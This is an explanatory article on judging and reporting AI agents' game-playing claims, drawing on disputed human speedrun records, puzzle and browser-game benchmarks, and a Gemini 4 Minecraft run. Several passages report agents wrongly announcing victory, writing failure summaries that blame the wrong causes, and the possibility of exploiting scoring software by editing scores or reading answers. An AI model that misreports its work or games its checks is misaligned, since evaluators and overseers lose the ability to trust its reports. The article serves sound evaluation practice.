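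An input log can prove that a run is possible, but a person could have written every input and credited them to an agent. A rerun can prove that the agent is able to finish, though a developer may still have helped it through the original run. A large claim may need both the log and a rerun.

Human records need the same scrutiny. If a leaderboard time is false, even an agent that plays perfectly can appear to lose to a person who never achieved that time.

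### Todd Rogers's Dragster time

Dragster is a 1980 drag-racing game for the Atari 2600 console. The player revs the engine, changes gear at the right moments and covers a short track in about six seconds. In 1982 Todd Rogers claimed a time of 5.51 seconds, which nobody matched for 35 years.

Rogers's evidence for his *Dragster* record was a Polaroid photo of the final time, according to HotHardware's *Gamer Loses Decades Old Atari Dragster Guinness World Record Over Cheating Allegations*. The game's publisher, Activision, printed the time in its newsletter. Wright, in *Longest-standing gaming record invalidated by Twin Galaxies*, explains that Rogers used the newsletter as proof when he submitted the time to Twin Galaxies, the record-keeping site, in 2001. Guinness World Records relied on Twin Galaxies when it named the time the longest-standing video game record in 2017. All three organisations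 were therefore relying on whatever Activision had seen in 1982.

That year the speedrunner Eric Koziel, known as Omnigamer, took the game's code apart and modeled it in a spreadsheet, as he describes in a TASVideos submission. The engine's revs and the current gear set a speed limit. At each update the car gains speed if it is below the limit, and the game adds the car's speed to the distance covered. The game updates its two players on alternate frames, so the timer moves in steps of about 0.03 seconds, and the possible times include 5.51, 5.54, 5.57 and 5.61.

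Koziel's best solution finishes in 5.57 seconds. The track is about 24,800 of the game's distance units long, and his car would have had to be about 158 units farther along to finish in 5.54. Finishing in 5.51 would have required roughly another 250 units, because the car's top speed is 253 units per update.

A model can leave out something that the real game allows. The speedrunner MrWint worried about this and took apart the game's roughly 800 instructions himself, as he explains in another TASVideos submission. He found that the game doesn't reset the engine's revs between races, so there are more possible starting settings than Koziel had assumed. MrWint's program searched all of them and found no time below 5.57. A third calculation, on a web page titled *Dragster*, used a different method. Its best distances at three starting positions match MrWint's exactly once the positions are numbered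 the same way.

The emulator could not have caused the result, because the game measures time by counting its own updates. However, playback on a real console was incomplete, because the run used both players' inputs and the TASVideos member who attempted it had equipment for only one player's.

The analysis rules out a time of 5.51 seconds only if the game was working normally. Koziel estimated that a car already in first gear during the countdown could finish in about 4.77 seconds. He could not tell whether Rogers had cheated, had a faulty console or had never recorded the time.

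Twin Galaxies removed all of Rogers's scores in 2018 and banned him. It could find neither the original evidence nor anyone willing to testify on the record to having seen it. Guinness World Records also withdrew its title. By then 13 people had reached 5.57 and nobody had reached 5.51, according to Kotaku's *Infamous Atari Player Disqualified From World Record After 35 Years*. Some evidence favoured Rogers. The game's designer, David Crane, did not doubt the record, and a 1983 newsletter had listed two other players with the same time. But nobody could find those players, and Crane was vouching for Activision's checks, which could not have caught a faulty console or a staged photo.

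A perfect Dragster agent would have seemed to lose to Rogers by 0.06 seconds, but would actually have tied the best human players. The fastest possible time for Dragster can be proved because the game is tiny and has no random events. Nobody could calculate it for Cyberpunk 2077.

### Dream's luck in Minecraft

In December 2020, volunteer moderators rejected a Minecraft speedrun of 19 minutes 24 seconds that Dream, one of the game's most popular YouTubers, had livestreamed. They objected that he had received useful items more often than chance could plausibly explain.

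To reach the final boss, a player needs up to 12 items called eyes of ender, each made from an ender pearl and powder from a blaze rod. The fastest way to get pearls is to trade gold with creatures called piglins, which give a random item in return. Creatures called blazes sometimes drop a rod when they die. The game's files set the chance of getting pearls from a trade at 20 in 423, or 4.7%, and the chance of a blaze dropping a rod at 50%. A speedrun.com forum thread titled *Don't Break The Chain* reproduces the moderators' report, which gives Dream's results over six consecutive livestreams in October 2020.

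| | Tries | Successes | Expected | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trades that gave pearls | 262 | 42 | 12.4 | 1 in 177 billion |
| Blazes that dropped a rod | 305 | 211 | 152.5 | about 1 in 110 billion |

These odds are too extreme as they stand, because people noticed the streams precisely because Dream was lucky. Some player somewhere will always have an unusually lucky week. The moderators therefore imagined an investigator, "Shifty Sam", who looks for the most damning data he can find, and calculated how often he would find something this unlikely by chance. They made four corrections:

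- **Stopping.** Dream may have stopped playing after a lucky run. The moderators calculated the chance that a series of trades would look this suspicious at any point up to the last one, not just at the end.
- **Choice of streams.** A player with n streams has n(n+1)/2 unbroken sequences of streams to pick from. The formula for at least one success in repeated attempts then gives an upper limit on the chance that any of them is this lucky.
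- **Choice of player.** The same formula applies, with each speedrunner who might have drawn attention counting as an attempt.
- **Choice of event.** Sam could also have looked at other random events, such as how often a piglin gives obsidian. The moderators multiplied the probability by the number of events he might have tried.

With round numbers for illustration, ten streams contain 55 sequences of consecutive streams. Correcting for the choice among 55 sequences, 1,000 players and ten kinds of event multiplies the probability of the pearl results by 550,000, to about 1 in 320,000. The rod results need less correction because the moderators had chosen the streams for their pearl results. Multiplying the rod probability by ten for the choice of event gives about 1 in 11 billion. The stopping correction would raise both probabilities somewhat, but both kinds of luck had to happen in the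 same streams, which is less likely than either alone.

The moderators also checked whether a bug could link the trades and the rods. Minecraft uses a separate source of random numbers for each, and neither could plausibly have favoured Dream. Other leading runners had much lower rates. The moderators' report used six consecutive streams, starting with his return to public streaming. PC Gamer's *A brief summary of the cheating scandal surrounding YouTube's biggest Minecraft speedrunner* wrongly describes these as his six "luckiest" livestreams, which would have been a serious flaw in the sample.

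An anonymous astrophysicist whom Dream hired to write a reply argued that cheating was not an unavoidable conclusion. The moderators rejected the reply, according to Smith's *Dream’s report on cheating accusations rejected by Minecraft Speedrunning team*. Commenters on *Dream Investigation Results Official Report by the Minecraft Speedrunning Team* (2020), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, said that even the odds calculated in the reply were between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million.

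They also objected to how the reply treated stopping. A runner stops trading once he has enough pearls, so each run tends to end on a success. But he starts trading again in the next run, and the moderators had counted all the runs together, including failed ones. Similarly, if every couple had children until they had a girl, about half of all children would still be girls. Only the end of the last run can bias the total, and the moderators had corrected for that. Gelman had not examined the case himself but suggested that Dream could do another run under controlled conditions.

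In 2021 Dream admitted that a modification to his game had been active during the runs. According to Kotaku Australia, he said he had not known this at the time and that the moderators had been "mostly right". The statistics could show that something had changed the odds, but not whether Dream had done so deliberately.

The livestreams showed the play but did not reveal the modification. An input log would not have shown whether the game was modified, because Minecraft uses the computer's clock, in billionths of a second, to help decide whether each blaze drops a rod. The same inputs would give different drops on each playback. A complete count of random events exposed the modification, and a tester can also take such a count from an agent's log.

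### When an agent declares its own success

People who claim false records usually know they are false, but a language model may report a win because it misread the screen. A harness that relies on that report will count the run as a success. Two benchmarks from 2026 avoid this by reading the game's state directly.

Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GameWorld*, test agents on 170 tasks in browser games. Other benchmarks often judge success by software that reads text off the screen, or by asking another model to look at it, and both can make mistakes. GameWorld's team instead added a small piece of code to each game that passes values such as the score, level, position and remaining lives to the evaluator. Across all the games, there are 233 such values, each chosen by hand because it matters to a task. After every step, the evaluator checks whether the agent has reached the target and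 calculates its progress:

progress = (score − starting score) / (target − starting score)

An agent that loses all its lives restarts within the same step limit, and its best progress counts. For example, if the task is to get from 0 to 1,000 points and an agent reaches 900, dies, and then reaches only 300, its progress is 90%. Ouyang and colleagues do this so that one early mistake does not ruin the score of an otherwise competent run. However, a success may come after several failures, so people in the baseline should get the same restarts.

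*LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 114 levels from six puzzle games, which they play from screenshots with mouse and keyboard. The levels are grouped into 16 objectives of up to ten levels, each with a one-hour time limit. The agent must finish by announcing that it has completed the objective and naming the evidence on the screen, but this announcement doesn't count towards the score. The agent succeeds only if the evaluator's records, which it can't see, show a win on every level. For four small models built to operate screens, the software responds to a first false claim of completion by telling the agent to continue, and ends the run after a second.

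Zhang and colleagues also measured how often agents quit before succeeding while they still had time left. Using only mouse and keyboard, GPT-6 Astra never did this, while one of the small models did it in 87.5% of its runs. The measure counts both agents that openly gave up and agents that wrongly declared victory, so it is not a rate of false claims.

Agents' explanations of their failures were also unreliable. In one game, the player moves screws between holes to free wooden boards, and a level becomes unwinnable, without warning, once all the spare holes are full. After such failures, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 24 summaries to guide its next attempt. In all of them it blamed causes such as clicks that had not registered, and it never mentioned that the holes had run out. An agent's notes can help a tester see what it was trying to do, but a log of the game's state is much better evidence of what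 happened.

Reading the game's state requires access to its internals, which is easy with browser games and harder with commercial ones. A tester may be able to read a commercial game's memory or save files. If not, someone has to watch the whole video.

### Exploits

Reading the game's state correctly does not show whether a win was legitimate. For example, the Q\*bert agent actually had nearly a million points in the game's memory.

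Speedrunners put runs that use glitches in separate categories. Dream's run, for example, was in a "glitchless" category. In the Atari game Barnstorming, the player flies a plane through a series of barns. Perfect Pacman's *New Developments on Barnstorming* (2018) describes how its author finished in 29.97 seconds on an original console by not flying through the required ten barns. This was faster than the disputed 32.04 seconds that Rogers had claimed. The moderators of speedrun.com accepted the run but gave it its own category, although it was faster than the best run in any other.

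The same approach works for agents. If an agent used a flaw through ordinary inputs in an official version of the game, the result is real, and the fair comparison is with people who may use the same flaw. The permitted techniques should also match when the human run uses a shortcut. In *SpeedrunBench*, comparing the models' Mario Kart 64 times with a human record that relies on a shortcut confuses driving skill with knowledge of the shortcut.

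An agent that exploits a flaw in the emulator, the harness or the scoring software, for example by changing its score in memory or reading the solutions from a file, has not played the game as claimed. Zhang and colleagues forbid agents to read the game's code, its hidden state or outside guides. They checked every scored run for access to the code or the answers and found none.

Some runs just need to be reported in the right category. Zhang and colleagues let agents write programs that work out moves from a screenshot, but score those runs separately. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 71.1% of the objectives with mouse and keyboard alone and 88.3% when it could also write code. Both scores are legitimate, but only the first comes from playing as the human tester did, who had no such programs and completed all 16 objectives.

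If a run uses an exploit that the rules did not cover, the tester should publish the run in a separate category and describe the exploit. Changing the rules afterwards and removing the run would hide what happened. If a new rule is added to the main ranking, every agent has to be tested again under it.

### Interventions, restarts and discarded runs

A single sentence from a developer can change what an agent does. Zhang and colleagues put GPT-5.6 Sol into 24 unwinnable positions in the game with the screws. Without help, it restarted the level to escape in 8 of them. When told truthfully, in one sentence, that the position required recovery, it did so in 23. No run then completed the level, because the agents usually made the same kind of mistake again. But in a long adventure game, where one dead end can hold up an agent for weeks, the same sentence might determine whether it finishes.

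Developers should log every message to the agent, every change to the harness, every restart and every loaded save, with the reason and the time on both clocks. The log should include help that seems trivial, such as closing a pop-up window, because readers can't judge whether help mattered if it isn't logged. Live streaming makes unreported help harder to hide, provided the stream shows the agent's inputs and instructions.

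Discarded runs need the same treatment. Zhang and colleagues do not score a run if the model's provider, the browser or the logging fails, or if someone stops it from outside. These exclusions are sensible because a network failure doesn't reflect the agent's skill, but a developer could use them to get rid of bad results. Suppose an agent would win 10 of 20 games, but the developers stop five of the games it is losing and cite connection problems. The reported win rate rises from 50% to 67%.

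Writing the exclusion rule before testing begins removes much of the temptation to discard runs with unwelcome results. The report should still list each discarded run, how far the agent had got and what went wrong. It should also mention small irregularities. Zhang and colleagues, for example, disclose that 18 of their 384 runs used an earlier set of instructions with some leftover text, and that those runs passed the same check for forbidden access.

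### How much evidence to ask for

The evidence should grow with the claim. Each row of the table adds to the ones above it.

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent finished the game once | Continuous video or a complete log, the game's version, and a list of all interventions |
| The agent was faster than ordinary players | Times on both clocks for every attempt, and the source of the human times |
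| The agent usually wins | A log of the game's state for every run, the seeds, the rule for stopping, and the discarded runs |
| The agent beat the human record | A replay or log that outsiders have checked against a clean copy, and proof that the human record is genuine |
| The agent is better than any human | A rerun by outsiders on new seeds, without the developers' involvement |

A rerun can be cheap. Zhang and colleagues estimate that all 384 of their runs cost about $868 at list prices. When a run takes days or costs thousands of dollars, outsiders can rerun part of it. If the developers publish save states from along the way, outsiders can choose a few at random, let the agent continue from each, and check whether it progresses at about the reported speed.

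Old human records often have no surviving evidence beyond the reported number. In that case, a tester should compare against the best record that does have evidence, even if it is slower, and mention the unsupported one. For Dragster, the record to use is 5.57 seconds.

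## Writing the report, and reading someone else's

Good evidence is of little use if the report leaves out what readers need to interpret it. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes an afternoon spent on two reports whose scores for the same model on the same programming test differed by about ten points. The reports used different harnesses, and neither had enough detail to decide which score to cite.

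Moghadasi and Ghaderi checked whether twelve well-known benchmark papers disclosed five things, including the harness and the cost. They scored each item 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. The eight papers about agents averaged 0.38, and none of them gave the cost of running the agents. One person did all the scoring, so some marks are debatable. But every zero was an omission rather than a false statement, which suggests that a checklist would help.

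### What to state

The examples in this table come from an invented test in which a language model and 30 people play Tetris.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Game version, difficulty and goal | Release 3.2 of a browser version, starting at level 5. The goal is the highest score in ten minutes of game time. |
| Human baseline and why the tester chose it | Median of 30 adults who rarely play Tetris, after an hour's practice, because the claim is about ordinary players. |
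| Model, harness and dates | The model's full name, harness version 1.4, 3 to 5 July 2026. |
| What the agent sees and how it acts | It receives a list of filled cells and picks a column and a rotation. People watch the screen and press keys. |
| Delay and pausing | The game pauses while the model thinks, so ten minutes of game time took about two hours. People could not pause. |
| Tools, prior knowledge and human help | The model could keep notes but not run code. It has probably read strategy guides. Nobody helped it during play. |
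| Seeds, attempts and discarded runs | 20 new seeds for both sides. Two of the agent's 22 runs ended when the provider's server failed, and it replayed those seeds. |
| Spread of results | Agent: median 41,000, range 9,000 to 88,000. People: median 35,000, range 2,000 to 120,000. |
| Evidence | Input logs of all 22 runs, and the copy of the game needed to replay them. |
| Cost | $310 for the 22 runs at July 2026 list prices, and $900 in pay for the people. |

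Filling in the table also shows the tester which claims the result can't support. Here the best person scored well above the agent's best game, so the agent did not outplay everyone. With scores this spread out, 20 games may be too few to show that the gap between medians of 41,000 and 35,000 isn't due to chance.

### The guidelines of Volz and Naujoks

Much of the table follows guidelines from Volz and Naujoks's *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (2020). They admired wins such as Deep Blue's and AlphaStar's but thought researchers could learn little from them about the strengths of different methods. The winning programs combined many components, cost too much to test extensively, and usually had no other program of the same standard to be compared with. Volz and Naujoks recommend reporting three kinds of information.

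The first part of the report describes the problem, including what the player has to do, how the game measures success, what the program receives from the game and sends back, and any constraints, such as a time limit for each move. Details matter because small changes can alter what a game tests. If fog hid some of the pieces on a chessboard, the goal would stay the same, but players would also have to allow for what they couldn't see. The description should also include any extra resources, such as a simulator for trying out moves or recordings of human games.

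The second is a description of the solution, meaning the program and what it took to build and run it. Volz and Naujoks ask what hardware and software the program used, and how much computing it needed in training and in play. They also ask what knowledge of the game the developers built in, such as a formula for judging positions whose constants came from an expert.

The third is how the tester measured performance: who the opponents were, how many games the agent played and how much those games varied. Twenty games on one map may show that a result was not a fluke, but they give little idea of how the agent would do on other maps.

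Volz and Naujoks presented the guidelines as a starting point and had not yet applied them to several games. They mainly wanted to compare programs with one another, and suggested human results to help interpret the scores. A report that compares people with machines therefore has to include more than they asked for about who the people were and why the tester chose them.

### What language models add

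In 2020 developers could usually list the knowledge they had put into a program. A language model gets much of its knowledge of a game from its training data, and the tester often can't find out what that data includes. The report can still state whether guides to the game were widely available before the model's training ended.

A model's name may not identify it either. Providers sometimes switch the model behind a name without announcing it, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for the date of each run.

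Then there is the harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, propose that every result come with a "Harness Card" covering seven areas:

- where the agent runs and how many steps it may take
- its tools
- what stays in its view and what goes into memory
- how it loops and retries
- what the harness records
- how it checks the agent's work
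- which actions need permission

They also tested three models with three harnesses on 100 programming tasks. A model's score varied by 8.5 to 13 points depending on the harness, while scores with the same harness varied by only 2.5 to 5 points between models. Each model came first with one of the harnesses.

The researchers were likely to find a large harness effect because they chose models with similar scores on an existing leaderboard, but harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate. One of the leads was only half a point, too small to mean anything on 100 tasks. So the experiment doesn't show that the harness generally matters more than the model, but if a harness can move a score by 13 points, readers need to know which one the tester used.

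*Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that the card has no place for the harness's version, the date of the experiments or the cost. Harnesses with similar success rates can differ widely in cost. In tests for *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), the choice of harness changed token costs up to 40-fold but success rates by at most 8 percentage points.

### The Gemini 4 Minecraft run

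Google DeepMind's *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, from October 2026, is a good report to practise on because it discloses a lot. Four copies of the language model Gemini 4 Argon each controlled a character in a newly generated world, and together they defeated the Ender Dragon in 27 hours and 14 minutes.

Each agent played by writing short programs, such as "walk to these coordinates and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks", instead of looking at the screen and pressing keys. It ran them through Mineflayer, a free library for building Minecraft bots, and then read the text that came back, which included its position, health and any errors. The team wrote 2,783 programs, and 22% of them ended in an error.

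In less than two hours, the team made iron tools, found diamonds and opened a portal to the Nether, the region where blazes live. About nine hours later, one agent estimated the location of the portal to the dragon by throwing two eyes of ender from different places, recording the direction each one flew, and calculating where the two lines crossed. Its estimate was only 43 metres from the portal room.

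The fight with the dragon took nearly 14 hours, about half of the run. Crystals on top of tall pillars kept healing the dragon, which killed the agents 69 times. About 21 hours into the run, one agent worked out that they could reach the crystals by stacking dirt beside the pillars. Over the whole run, the agents died 605 times, or about once every 2.7 minutes.

Marked against the table for Tetris, the paper does like this:

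| What to state | Mark | What the paper gives |
|---|---|---|
| Game version, difficulty and goal | Met | Java Edition 1.20.4, survival mode, Easy; defeat the dragon |
| Human baseline and why | Partly met | A 45-hour median and a record under seven minutes, with no reason for choosing them |
| Model, harness and dates | Partly met | The model and the library, but no library version or date of the run |
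| What the agent sees and how it acts | Met | Text from the game in, programs out |
| Delay and pausing | Partly met | Time spent running programs and length of the restarts, but not how quickly agents responded to events |
| Tools, prior knowledge and human help | Partly met | A list of tools, and an acknowledgement that the model knew the game; most instructions only in summary |
| Seeds, attempts and discarded runs | Partly met | One run, "the first launch we tried", in a random world; no seed number |
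| Spread of results | Missing | Nothing to report from a single run, as the researchers acknowledge |
| Evidence | Partly met | Complete logs exist, but the paper does not tell outsiders where to get them |
| Cost | Met | About $520 up to the win, with token counts and the prices used |

The human figures are the hardest part to interpret. The researchers give the median completion time from HowLongToBeat and the speedrun record, and add in the same sentence that the agents played as a team of four, on Easy, and through programs. They never claim that the agents were faster than people.

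Still, readers will compare 27 hours with 45. Minecraft doesn't require players to hunt the dragon, and many spend a long time building and exploring first, so the 45 hours probably include a lot of play unrelated to the agents' goal. The four agents also played for 27 hours each, about 109 hours in total, or 2.4 times the human median. Comparing that total with one person's time would be unfair to the agents, because four people playing together would probably not finish four times as fast as one. A suitable baseline would be several teams of four people who play on Easy and try to kill the dragon as soon as possible.

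The agents also had information that people lack. Mineflayer gave them the exact blocks and creatures around them, including blocks behind solid rock. They could also read the dragon's internal state, which they studied between attempts. An add-on planned their walking routes. This is much more than help with reading the screen, so the result describes the agents and the library together. The researchers disclose these advantages in their section on limits, along with the Easy setting, on which monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player.

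Speed, on the other hand, favoured people. The game kept running while the agents thought, and each character had a program running only about 40% of the time. The paper's totals imply that each agent started a program about every 2 minutes 20 seconds. For about 85 seconds of that time, its character had no program running, apart from any background routines left by an earlier program. Some of the 605 deaths probably happened during these gaps, but the researchers sort the deaths by cause, not by whether a program was running.

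The 27 hours and 14 minutes include about 20 minutes when the world stood still during six server restarts. The server saved the world every five minutes and went back to the latest save after a failure, so a restart could undo a few minutes of progress or a death. The researchers do not describe what the six restarts undid. It probably made little difference over 27 hours, but a sentence about it would have settled the question.

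This was the first launch, so the researchers did not pick a lucky success from a series of failures. But one win in one run is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. The world may also have been favourable, since an agent found 55 blocks of lava in a village and the team had its Nether portal within 1 hour and 42 minutes. With the seed, outsiders could generate the same world and judge how easy it was.

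The agents also had a web search tool. The evidence that they did not look up strategies is that none of their game programs contacted the internet, and neither their chat nor a report by a fifth agent that observed the run mentions a web source. But an agent could have used the search tool without leaving a trace in any of these places. A log of each agent's tool calls would be better evidence.

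The researchers believe this is the first time AI agents have completed Minecraft on their own from start to finish. They cite two recent community projects that also reported killing the dragon. In one, a Claude Opus 5 agent did it on Normal difficulty, which is harder, using 37 ready-made Minecraft tools. The other used a known speedrun seed and the Peaceful setting. The Gemini agents had only the standard library and its route planner, with no other tools or strategy from people. They may well be the first to win under those conditions, but calling them the first to beat Minecraft would be too broad.

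### What the headlines kept

The paper's abstract mentions Easy difficulty, the use of Mineflayer and the 605 deaths, but the headline of Dent's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* (2026) mentions none of them. The headline is true, because nobody gave the agents any input during the run. But many readers will imagine an AI that watches the screen and plays the way they do.

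Some articles added mistakes. Leong (2026) writes in *Google's Gemini AI Agents Beat Minecraft After 27 Hours* that the agents relied on "multimodal reasoning", which normally means working with images as well as text, but they played from text alone. Miranda (2026), in *Gemini 4 logra lo imposible y termina 'Minecraft' sin ayuda humana*, announces that Gemini has done the impossible. He writes that the agents had no special tools made for Minecraft, then in the next sentence that they played through Mineflayer, which is a tool made for Minecraft.

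Miranda also puts the cost of the run at $1,620, which is the standard-price figure for the whole session, including the observer agent and a day of activity after the win. The researchers estimate that the run up to the win cost about $520 at the model's introductory prices, or $1,040 at its standard prices. Because the same paper gives all three figures, a cost needs a note of what it covers and which prices it uses.

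Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* did much better. Its full headline also mentions the agents' 2,783 programs, the 605 deaths, Easy difficulty and the estimated $520. It leaves out the agents' biggest advantage, detecting blocks behind solid rock, but so does the paper's abstract. The abstract names Mineflayer, but the paper doesn't explain what information it gives the agents until near the end. Researchers who want the press to report the main advantage should put it in the abstract.

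### Rewriting three loose claims

**"Beats humans."** This phrase suggests a contest, but no people played against the agents or tried the same world. The run supports a narrower claim: "Four Gemini 4 agents defeated Minecraft's final boss on Easy difficulty without human help during the run." After a contest, the report can name the opponent and the score, as in "Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½ over six games."

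**"Faster than the average player."** The 45 hours come from volunteers who logged their own times, and most of them presumably played alone and on various settings. A supportable version would be: "A team of four agents took 27 hours on Easy. Players who log their times on HowLongToBeat report a median of 45 hours, but they did not play under the same conditions." If this seems too long, it is better to drop the comparison than to shorten it. The claim would be weak even for an agent that played alone and in real time if its lead were as small as Lumine 2's, which was about 3% over the median player of Cyberpunk 2077.

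A tester should call an agent's overall play "superhuman" only if it reliably beats the best human results under comparable conditions. The agents were not superhuman in speed, since the record holder finished a random world more than 230 times as fast. They can detect blocks behind rock, which no human can do, but that ability comes from the library. A claim about persistence has better support: "The agents worked towards one goal for 27 hours, through 605 deaths, without human input."

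### Is full disclosure worth the trouble?

Disclosure takes work, and most people will read only the headline, so a developer might reasonably conclude that a ten-line disclosure table is wasted effort. Three of the four articles on the Minecraft run left the difficulty out of their headlines, although it was in the paper's abstract.

Much of this work can be automated, however. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote patches of about 30 lines each that make two existing harnesses save a record at the end of every run, with details such as the model, tools, date, tokens used and cost. After the setup, each record takes almost no work, and it helps the team remember how it got last month's result. Software can't choose a human baseline or explain why someone discarded a run, so the tester has to write those parts, which takes a few minutes if they noted the reasons at the time. Testing people is expensive,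 but a tester who can't afford it can leave out the human comparison.

A full report is also useful even if few people read it, because one careful reader is enough to correct a mistake. Anyone can correct the $1,620 figure, for example, because the paper gives the costs separately. Full disclosure doesn't make a badly designed comparison sound, but it lets other people find the flaw.

The headline sentence needs only two or three items from the table:

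- **The number of runs and successes.** Without it, readers will assume that the agent can usually do what it did once.
- **The biggest difference from how people play.** For Jev's run through Pokémon Red, this would be that a guide chose its goals. If there are several candidates, the tester should pick the one that would most change a reader's opinion of the result.
- **Which people the agent is compared with.** This is necessary only if the sentence mentions people at all.

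One sentence could report the Minecraft run in 26 words, fewer than are in the Tom's Hardware headline: "In a single run, a team of four Gemini 4 agents beat Minecraft on Easy in 27 hours, using programs that read the game's data directly."
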